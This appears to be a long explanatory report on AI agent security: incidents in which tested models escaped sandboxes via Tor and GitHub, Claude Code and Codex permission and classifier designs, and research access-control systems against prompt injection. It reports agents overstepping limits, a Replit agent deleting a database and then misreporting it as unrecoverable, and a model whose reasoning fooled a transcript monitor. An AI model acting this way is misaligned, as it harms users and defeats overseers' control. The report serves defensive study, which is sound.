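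On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour. By then the activity had been going on for up to three days, because AISI had no monitor designed to watch the exercise in real time. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

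The agents had far more access than they needed to download tools. Limiting them to a list of permitted sites would have been safer, but the list would probably have included GitHub, where much of this happened, because programmers download tools there. Programmers also use GitHub to propose changes to other people's code, so least privilege here means allowing downloads from the site while blocking new accounts and posts. AISI is now building finer network controls for these exercises and requires a reason each time internet access is opened.

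AISI hadn't told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led them to believe that the exercise had no solution within its limits. But these problems can't be the whole explanation, because agents misbehaved even in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

### An operational failure or an alignment failure?

Anthropic's July report called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. A *harness* is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. Anthropic argued that the models had done what the exercise asked while wrongly believing the targets were simulated. Security executives quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* also blamed preventable human mistakes, although several of them run companies that sell security products.

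By September Anthropic had changed its view and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open network. It said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the models believed when its evidence was mostly their own statements.

The evidence against Mythos 5 is strong. Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of output from the run separately, and they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly said the systems were real at only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then replayed the point where the model was deciding whether to publish the package, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model said the target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned that route every time only when told outright that the machine was on the public internet,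 and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

Training may be part of the cause. Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for accepting failure. It released a version without this training, which its staff found more usable, and now calls that choice a mistake. Anthropic hasn't found a single root cause.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions about their own case. They report that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results with other companies' models. They advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

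Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. That seems unlikely, since Anthropic has admitted mistakes in its training and supervision, and GitHub confirmed that the agents in AISI's tests had broken its rules. METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff, but it doesn't appear to have published findings by early December.

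Both explanations can be right. The models couldn't have reached anyone if the network had been closed, and a more cautious model would probably have done less damage. Most companies that use agents buy the model from someone else, so the network is the part they can fix themselves.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic had begun a company-wide security effort in April, including blocking all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. It concedes that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and moved its riskiest sandboxes to stronger isolation.

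Anthropic has since asked every partner that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a common set of practices. The sandbox should have no internet access by default, and partners should verify this before every evaluation. The tested model should first look for ways out of the sandbox under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report any it finds. Partners should also confirm that each exercise can be solved, because agents are more likely to stray when a target is offline. The prompt must list the permitted targets and actions, and a monitor given these limits should end any run that breaks them.

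In Anthropic's own tests, new software now blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that the software reliably catches the behaviour seen in the incidents. Newer models also behave better, but still need such controls. In an Anthropic simulation modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The simulation deliberately tries to provoke such behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

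A separate monitor, which reads transcripts after the event, did less well. It flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning helped in the research model's case, where the monitor caught the incident only because the model had written that it was causing harm. Anthropic is now working on making the monitor less easily misled by a model's reasoning, and has added another monitor aimed at incidents of this kind.

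## Claude Code and Codex: how coding agents are given permission

Many companies let coding agents work on their files and live systems, though few will ever run hacking tests like Anthropic's or OpenAI's. An agent with that access can do serious damage without breaking into anything if it makes a mistake or somebody else takes control of it.

### Mistakes and hijackings

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database with records of more than 1,000 business executives. The investor Jason Lemkin, who was using the agent to build the project, had told it not to change anything without permission, but it still had enough access to delete the data. It then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin restored it, and Replit began separating test databases from live ones.

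Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, lists milder cases from the company's internal log. Claude deleted shared branches of a code base after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager, meaning the agent was trying to help but went further than the user intended.

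Hijacking can cost far more. In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism's November report on Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the takeover of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool, which was Binance's own, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If so, tighter limits on that tool might have helped more than any defence against the attackers' AI.

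### What each product does by default

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can run on a developer's computer, where an agent without limits could do anything the developer can. Both have a permission system, which controls whether an action may start, and a sandbox, which restricts what a command can reach while it runs. By default, Claude Code relies on the permission system, while Codex relies much more on the sandbox.

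The table follows Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as it stood in May.

| The agent wants to | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Goes ahead, but asks the user the first time it reads outside the project folder | Goes ahead in the project folder |
| Run a command | A second model checks it first, unless it only reads files or a rule already covers it | Runs it in the sandbox, and asks the user before running it outside |
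| Reach a website | The second model normally allows reading and blocks sending private data | Asks the user, but can search a stored copy of web results |
| Change a live system | The second model blocks releases, database changes and mass deletions unless the user named the specific action | Asks the user, because the action needs network access |

Claude Code used to ask the user before most edits, commands and network connections. In August 2026 Anthropic began to replace these requests with *auto mode*, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions. Auto mode is now the default on every plan, but Claude Code still starts by asking in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

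Suppose a bookshop's developer asks Claude Code to fix the page where customers place orders. Before Claude runs the shop's tests, Claude Code checks whether the developer has set a rule to always allow the action, always refuse it or always ask. Anthropic stresses that the software enforces these rules, not the model. If no rule applies and the action goes beyond reading or editing project files, the classifier decides whether to allow it. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude gets the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer.

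The developer can also type a limit such as "don't deploy until I've checked". The classifier will then block deployments, but it finds the limit by rereading the conversation, so the limit is lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must always apply. No fixed rule enforced Lemkin's instruction to the Replit agent.

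Claude Code's sandbox was still off by default in October, according to Anthropic. With the sandbox on, shell commands can change files only in the project folder and a few other places, and they can't reach any website until it is permitted. They can still read most files on the computer, including saved passwords, except any the developer has listed as protected. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless it has been set to stop instead. This default is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

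Codex starts with its sandbox on and its network access off. The version that runs on OpenAI's servers also removes stored passwords and keys after setting up the project and before the agent begins work, so a hijacked agent cannot steal them. Codex always requires approval to use a connected app's tool if the tool is labelled as destructive, but this protection depends on the toolmaker having added the label.

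Codex users can also have a second model answer approval requests, through a feature called Auto-review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same. The reviewer considers only actions that would otherwise need the user's approval, and never checks what the agent does inside the sandbox. In September, OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") still recommended asking the user for most tasks. Users of the desktop app had to turn on Auto-review in the settings before they could choose it.

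### Permitted websites and untrusted folders

Administrators of Claude Code and Codex can list the websites that an agent's commands may reach. For its own staff, OpenAI lets Codex connect to expected sites, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

An agent can still leak data through a permitted site, as Anthropic learned from its office-work agent, Claude Cowork. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Cowork has to reach Anthropic's own servers to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude send a user's other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The sandbox had worked as designed, since the servers were on its list of permitted destinations. Anthropic now lets through only requests that carry the session's own token. AISI had a similar problem with GitHub, where its agents could do much more than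 download tools.

Permission systems also need to be running before the agent reads anything untrusted. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code acted on material in a project folder before the user had said whether to trust it. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's decision.

### Approving by habit

Within weeks of launching Claude Code, Anthropic noticed that users were paying less attention to its permission requests. Anthropic's usage data shows that users approved about 93% of these requests in spring 2026 and 97% by August, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

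Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But many users had also set up ways to avoid being asked. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules to allow certain commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any program. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of staff who used Codex had allowed every command beginning with "python".

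Anthropic then tested directly whether people pay attention to the requests they are asked to approve. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. At some point in each session, the software replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

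The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer at work, since they weren't protecting their own code. They also didn't know the study was about approvals. The 13.6% is therefore probably too low for a professional whose own database is at risk. The decline during a session is harder to explain this way, and it matches what Anthropic saw in ordinary use.

When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Users probably reject many of those plans for their quality rather than their safety, but the rejections still suggest that people read questions that come up rarely and are in plain language.

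### Fewer questions

The simplest way to reduce reviewer fatigue is to ask for approval less often, and a sandbox does this without anyone having to judge each command. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect at OpenAI with 10,000 Codex actions. Of these, 9,280 (about 93%) stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted the user. With Auto-review, the second model approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way forward in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so the user had three questions to answer instead of 720.

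OpenAI advises users who still get too many requests to adjust the sandbox, for example by adding a folder, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve the same thing repeatedly.

### How often the second model is wrong

Both companies have published the share of dangerous actions that their reviewing models let through. Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, to attack its classifier.

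| Tested by | Dangerous actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Invented overeager actions | 9.7% |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Invented prompt injections of three kinds | 0.7% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | The commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
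| Apollo Research, 2026 | Invented attacks, after Anthropic's repairs | 7% |

These rates come from different sets of cases, so they can't be used to rank the products. The 17% is the most realistic because it comes from actions Claude actually tried to take, but it represents only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. It also describes a classifier that Anthropic has since replaced with an improved one. OpenAI's 0.7% excludes attacks that delete or alter data. With those included, the reviewer missed 9.8%, although OpenAI says most of the missed cases weren't serious.

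Apollo's test is stronger evidence that the repairs worked, because part of it used attacks that Anthropic never saw. In that part, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of the attacks it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

In March, Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by staff. A quick first check had flagged 8.5%, and a slower second check cleared most of those. The second check also cleared some dangerous actions, raising the miss rate on 52 overeager ones from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic could have chosen a safer classifier that interrupted users far more often, but they might then have turned it off.

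OpenAI's reviewer refused 0.9% of the requests its staff had approved. Some of those refusals may have been correct, since staff sometimes approve requests by habit.

Even a low false-alarm rate adds up over a session. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer's engineering team reports that about 10% of its sessions included a blocked action, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is effective. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.996^26) of at least one false alarm. The 10% figure can't show whether the classifier prevented any harm unless we also know what it blocked.

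Anthropic gives three examples from its own staff in which Claude clearly overstepped. In one, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and delete training jobs that were using hundreds of processors. In another, after an upload failed, it tried to publish an internal report on a public site. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to get full administrative control.

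Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. It found harmful actions as serious as deleting live data, which the user hadn't explicitly requested, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Both figures rely on a model's grading of the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from who uses each mode and for what.

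### A comparison of the two products

Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex against prompt injection in July 2026. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 5.83% of the time with Auto-review and 19.03% of the time with full access.

These results are only limited evidence of how well the reviewers work. Even with no permission checks, the newest Claude models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks, so auto mode had almost none left to stop. Auto-review was associated with a drop of more than two thirds in successful attacks on Codex, a larger measured benefit than auto mode's. The test also left out the protections in each company's own browser extension, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards. The test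 covered only 72 scenarios, so Anthropic's clean result doesn't rule out a different attack that works.

### Can the reviewer share the agent's mistakes?

Trębacz and colleagues argue that a separate reviewer helps because the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat an approval as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. This addresses the pressure to finish, but two models with similar training may still miss the same problems, as Yang and colleagues found in code review.

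The makers' choice of models doesn't rule this out. Claude Code's classifier is another Claude model, normally Sonnet 5, but if Sonnet 5 isn't available, Claude Code may use the same model that is doing the work. Codex's reviewer is also a Codex agent.

Anthropic tries to make the classifier and the agent less alike by giving them different information. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier to approve a bad action, and hostile text on a web page can't reach it directly. In Anthropic's tests, adding the withheld material made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Without that material, however, the classifier sometimes can't tell where a detail came from, such as whether Claude looked up the name of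 a job or made it up.

OpenAI's reviewer sees the agent's relevant tool results but not its hidden reasoning, and can look things up itself. This gives it more evidence, but also exposes it to text an attacker may have written. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and the company doesn't expect this kind of reviewer ever to offer firm guarantees. OpenAI also warns that a model deliberately hiding its aims could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox.

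In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, however, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to correct this with better instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

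People and classifiers can also miss the same dangerous commands. The tester study allows a rough check of this. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that auto mode blocked (15%). If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so some commands were apparently harder for both to recognise. Asking a tired person to check after the classifier would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

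An attacker who fools the user defeats both. In an authorised exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt that looked like routine work. Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the employee had asked for the work, a reviewer that compares actions with the user's wishes would not have flagged it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outbound network access would have stopped the attack.

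The evidence supports replacing habitual approval with review by a second model, at least for routine work. It doesn't show that the second model beats a careful person, because the tests didn't measure how well a careful person does. Anthropic said in March that someone who checks every action carefully would arguably be less safe after switching. People are more likely to check that carefully when they get three questions a day than when they get 720, which is a good reason to set up the sandbox before choosing the reviewer.

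### What is left to a person

In auto mode, Claude Code still asks the user to approve some actions, regardless of the classifier. It asks before running a command it recognises as deleting the user's home folder or the whole disk, and doesn't run the command if nobody answers within two minutes. An organisation can also require human approval for tools and commands it chooses.

The classifier never approves sending secrets or private code to an outside destination, so users who want to do that have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. By default, it also stops Claude from merging a code change that no human has approved, which protects one of the release checks described earlier.

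Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes important changes to live systems. The software blocks such changes by default, but it counts a user's message naming the exact action as approval, so the user may never see the final command.

With Codex's recommended setting, a person decides every request to go beyond the sandbox. With Auto-review on, the second model makes almost all of these decisions, including those about tools labelled destructive, but the user still decides which apps Codex may operate on screen. The reviewer refuses the most dangerous actions outright, and Codex stops working after three refusals in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse it.

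### What organisations do in practice

Many organisations let AI make decisions before they can check the results. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said they now let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. About three in ten would let an agent change a live system without anyone checking its work. While 84% said they could see how AI systems use their data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

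The 70% would include a company that lets an agent sort support tickets without human approval, so those organisations may not have removed approval altogether. The answers are also the respondents' own estimates. Raghu Nandakumara, who comments on the results, works for Illumio, which sells software that restricts connections inside networks and so benefits from concern about access.

Three quarters of the organisations had at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter reported an agent connecting to a system without security approval, and similar shares reported agents accessing data they shouldn't have seen or starting actions nobody had approved. When asked for their two main controls on AI, organisations ranked instructions and constraints built into the AI itself near the top. Only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may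 do, which ranked last. According to Nandakumara, this is because it's hard to say in advance what a new agent will need, so organisations plan to restrict it once they understand it better, and rarely do.

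## Research systems that give an agent only the access its task needs

Researchers are trying to set an agent's access limits for each task, instead of granting broad access and cutting it back later. Some of their systems blocked every attack in the researchers' own tests, but each depends on someone describing the permitted access correctly.

### Why an account's permissions don't fit an agent

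Ordinary access control gives an account its rights before the work starts. Because an agent chooses its steps as it goes, its account must have every right it might need for any task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that uses a common type of GitHub token. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise one project's open issues, but the token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project its user can reach.

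Prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions hidden in what it reads, makes access beyond what the task needs more dangerous. A language model may not tell a stranger's text from its user's request, because it receives both in the same form. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report that an instruction in a public GitHub project led an agent to read its user's private projects and publish them.

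This is a new form of an old problem, the *confused deputy*, in which someone tricks a program into using its authority on their behalf. For example, a phone app that isn't allowed to know the phone's location might get it through the settings app. An ordinary permission check doesn't prevent this, because the settings app is allowed to know the location. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that systems should check each use of a tool as it happens, including whose authority the agent is using and for what task.

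### One task, four sets of limits

Suppose a manager asks an agent to total last month's invoices and email the sum to the firm's accountant. The invoices come from suppliers, so any of them could contain a hostile instruction. The agent's limits determine how much harm such an instruction can do.

| What the agent may do | What a hostile invoice could still cause |
|---|---|
| Use the manager's whole account | The agent sends any file to anyone, deletes messages or changes settings |
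| Use only two tools, one for reading files and one for sending email | The agent emails the payroll file to a stranger |
| Read only the November invoice folder, and email only the accountant | The agent sends the accountant a false message, such as a request to pay a new bank account |
| As above, but only numbers from the invoices may enter the email | The agent reports a wrong total |

The third row limits the tools' *arguments*, the details the agent passes to them, such as a folder or a recipient. This keeps the firm's files away from strangers. The fourth row also protects the accountant, who would probably trust a message from the manager's account. The firm already faced the remaining risk, since a dishonest supplier can also mislead a human bookkeeper.

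### AC4A: permission for named resources

Sharma and Grossman (2026) built AC4A, a system that enforces limits like those in the third row, at the University of Washington. Each permission combines an action, such as "read" or "create", with a resource. Resources form a tree, like folders on a computer, and permission for one branch covers everything below it. The manager could let the agent read the invoices for November 2026 and create messages to the accountant.

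AC4A intercepts each tool call before it runs. A function supplied by the application's developer works out from the call's arguments which permissions it needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted from those the call needs, and allows the call only if none remain. If a manager has granted access to November's invoices and the agent asks for invoices from 1 November to 5 December, AC4A refuses the call and shows the manager that permission for the five days in December is missing.

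The same permissions apply when the agent uses a browser. A configuration file links parts of each web page to resources, and AC4A hides the parts the agent isn't allowed to see. Anything the file doesn't mention stays visible. Sharma and Grossman chose this default because most of a page is headings, logos and menus, but it means the agent can see restricted data if someone forgets to list it.

Sharma and Grossman tested AC4A with two demonstrations, a noughts-and-crosses game and a flight booking that involved Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read June's calendar could not read July's or add an event in June, and it could not see the credit card until the user allowed it. The demonstrations show that the checks can work on real websites. They did not measure how many attacks AC4A blocks, how much useful work it prevents or how much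 it slows an agent down.

AC4A's permissions also last until someone removes them, so an agent allowed to change one calendar event can later delete another on the same day. AC4A can't yet express a limit such as "spend less than $200". In the invoice task, it would stop the agent from sending files to a stranger, but it doesn't track how a malicious invoice affects the message to the accountant.

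### SEAgent: rules about where information has been

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that records how information moves between the user, agents, tools and databases during a request. Someone first labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads or changes things, how sensitive its actions are, and whether its results are private or trustworthy. Rules then forbid information from taking certain routes. One standard rule blocks an agent that has read unfiltered text from outside from using tools that change or run anything of moderate or high sensitivity.

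This rule could stop the invoice task. If the firm labels its invoice reader as external and unfiltered, and its email tool as moderately sensitive, the agent can't email anyone, including the accountant, after reading an invoice. The firm can add an exception for the accountant's address, because SEAgent applies more specific rules first. To protect the accountant, the exception would also have to restrict the message to a fixed form, which SEAgent can do by matching patterns in the email tool's arguments. SEAgent allows any action that no rule covers.

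Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with prompt injections. Attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent, 0.82% against an earlier defence called IsolateGPT, and never against SEAgent. No attacks succeeded against SEAgent on a second benchmark either. The researchers had no large benchmark for attacks that pass from one agent to another and relied on a case study.

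The tests measured useful work on tasks other than AgentDojo's, so they don't show how many AgentDojo tasks SEAgent would have prevented. In the first test, SEAgent raised only two false alarms, both because Wikipedia was labelled unfiltered. Its accuracy was about 8 percentage points below the unprotected agent's on tasks that needed two tools, and about 4 points above it on the others.

SEAgent performed worse with its memory component, which carries information from one request to the next. Average accuracy fell from 73.0% to 68.3%, which Ji and colleagues call a modest difference, but on two-tool tasks it fell from 74.4% to 50.0%. One-tool tasks took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8 and used 35% more tokens. In longer conversations between several agents, SEAgent used 32% to 39% fewer tokens than the comparison system because it carried less history forward. Ji and colleagues applied no security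 rules in that test, so it didn't measure how much work the rules would block.

### CaMeL: making the plan before reading the invoices

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps hostile text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works:

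1. A planning model sees the manager's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the invoices. It writes a short program that opens the November folder, gets the amount from each invoice, adds the amounts and emails the total to the accountant.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When a step involves reading an invoice, a second model does the reading. This model has no tools, so it can't act on a hostile instruction.
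3. The software keeps track of where each value came from, and checks the firm's rules before each tool call.

An invoice therefore can't add a step to the plan, but it can affect which planned steps run, for example if the program sends the manager a request for help whenever an amount is missing.

A fixed plan isn't enough, because the invoices still supply some of the values. If the manager had asked the agent to email the accountant named on the latest invoice, a hostile invoice could name someone else. Ji and colleagues demonstrated a similar problem in a simulated smart home, where CaMeL followed the right plan but gave access to the wrong person. CaMeL's checks on where values came from are meant to prevent this, but they work only if someone has written a rule that an email address may not come from an invoice.

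*Information-flow control* attaches labels to data and enforces rules about where the data may go. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label marks it as public or secret. Combined data takes the stricter label, so a text based on one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted.

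Confidentiality labels can also list the permitted readers, as in FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). Suppose the manager and the accountant may read the invoices, while the manager and the personnel officer may read the payroll. Only people on both lists may read a text that draws on both the invoices and the payroll, which in this case means only the manager. If payroll figures got into the email, a rule based on these labels would stop it from going to the accountant.

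FIDES can also force the reading model to answer in a fixed format, such as a single number. A number can't contain an instruction, so the firm can safely let it through. The table's fourth row shows this protection.

FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable rules. Attacks succeeded when the rules were off, so hiding text from the planner was not enough protection by itself. With the rules applied to both systems, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. A basic agent puts everything it reads into one conversation, so a single untrusted email can restrict all its later actions. With the rules off, FIDES did 6.3% worse than the basic agent because its design is more complicated.

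Both models are now old. Peters-Gill and colleagues extended CaMeL and found that stronger models lost less useful work under the extended version, so the loss from such designs may be shrinking.

Another advantage is that these rules don't rely on the model to recognise an attack. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL needs no access to the model's internals. The paper also contrasts CaMeL with an operating-system sandbox, which can't distinguish a legitimate email from one carrying stolen data if it permits email.

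### Agents that choose the more powerful tool

An agent may use more access than it needs, even within its limits. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) presents a test of this called ToolPrivBench. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite its finding that, across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases.

Each scenario offered three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could do the job. The ordinary tools returned a temporary error at first, such as a lost connection. The equivalent in the invoice task would be the folder reader timing out and the agent turning to an administrator's tool that searches the whole company. The agent failed a scenario if it used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

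The rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B. Errors had a large effect on tool choice. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

The 30% figure therefore mostly reflects how agents react when a tool fails. In a later test, Qwen3-8B used powerful tools in 8.1% of scenarios when every tool worked, compared with 56.6% under the standard test's conditions. All the tools were simulated, and the newest models weren't included. But temporary errors are common in real systems, so the behaviour still matters.

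Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce how often it chose tools with more privileges than the task needed. It cut one model's harmful-behaviour score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but that model's over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at tool choice worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices from 64.9% to 27.0%.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler approach in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They labelled each tool with its level of access and a cost from 1 to 10, and in October ran the 544 scenarios on eight models. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model.

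| What the model was given | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| An instruction to prefer the least access | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and the instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels alone halved the first figure but barely changed the second. The model usually tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one, even though retrying any ordinary tool would have worked. The instruction, which included advice to retry, made a bigger difference. Even with both the labels and the instruction, the model used a powerful tool in about two out of five scenarios. A firm that doesn't want its agent to search the whole company should therefore not give it a tool that can.

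An agent can also be too cautious to be useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely chose a powerful tool, but without extra guidance it completed only 19.9% of the scenarios, because it usually stopped and reported the errors.

### Elastic least privilege

Some tasks need more access as they go on. In October 2026, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa proposed *elastic least privilege*, which allows this without giving the agent broad access permanently. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more, up to a maximum set by its owner. Each borrowed permission expires, and uses up a limited budget while the agent holds it. The agent can see how much of the budget each permission uses and return it early. When the budget runs out, the agent loses all its borrowed permissions.

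Some combinations are forbidden at any price. In one version of the proposal, an agent may not combine untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change things. The cost rises as it gets closer to having all three:

cost per minute = power × repetition factor ÷ (1 − share of the forbidden combination)

In the paper's example, reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The repetition factor starts at 1 and rises when the agent keeps asking for more. The invoice folder contains untrusted text and sensitive data, which are two of the three parts of the forbidden combination, so reading it uses 1 × 1 ÷ (1 − 2/3) = 3 units a minute.

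The agent then can't send the email, because that would complete the combination. Giving up access to the folder doesn't help, since the agent may retain what it read. The manager would have to approve an exception, or a trusted program would have to pass only the total to a separate session that can send email. Either is inconvenient for such an ordinary task, but the second has the same effect as the fourth row of the invoice table.

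The budget limits how much access an agent can hold, even if an attacker controls the agent. With the example's budget of 600 units and a refill of 5 a minute, the agent can spend at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units in an hour unless the owner approves more. That is enough to keep five such folders open for the whole hour. But an agent can copy a folder in seconds, so the budget doesn't prevent theft. The paper recommends forbidding any access whose misuse can't be undone, or requiring approval for each use.

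The only trial of the budget was a short simulation with invented settings. A hijacked agent borrowed access to eight private projects for 11 to 18 minutes each, but the ban on the forbidden combination stopped it from publishing them. The test with Qwen3.5-397B and the other models used visible costs but did not enforce a budget. The proposal also assumes that every route to the firm's data passes through the system that issues permissions. Such a system could easily miss a route like OpenAI's package service.

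### Who writes the rules?

For each of these systems, someone has to specify what the tools do and what the agent may do with them. AC4A requires a function for every application and a configuration file for every website. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining these to be AC4A's most serious practical limitation.

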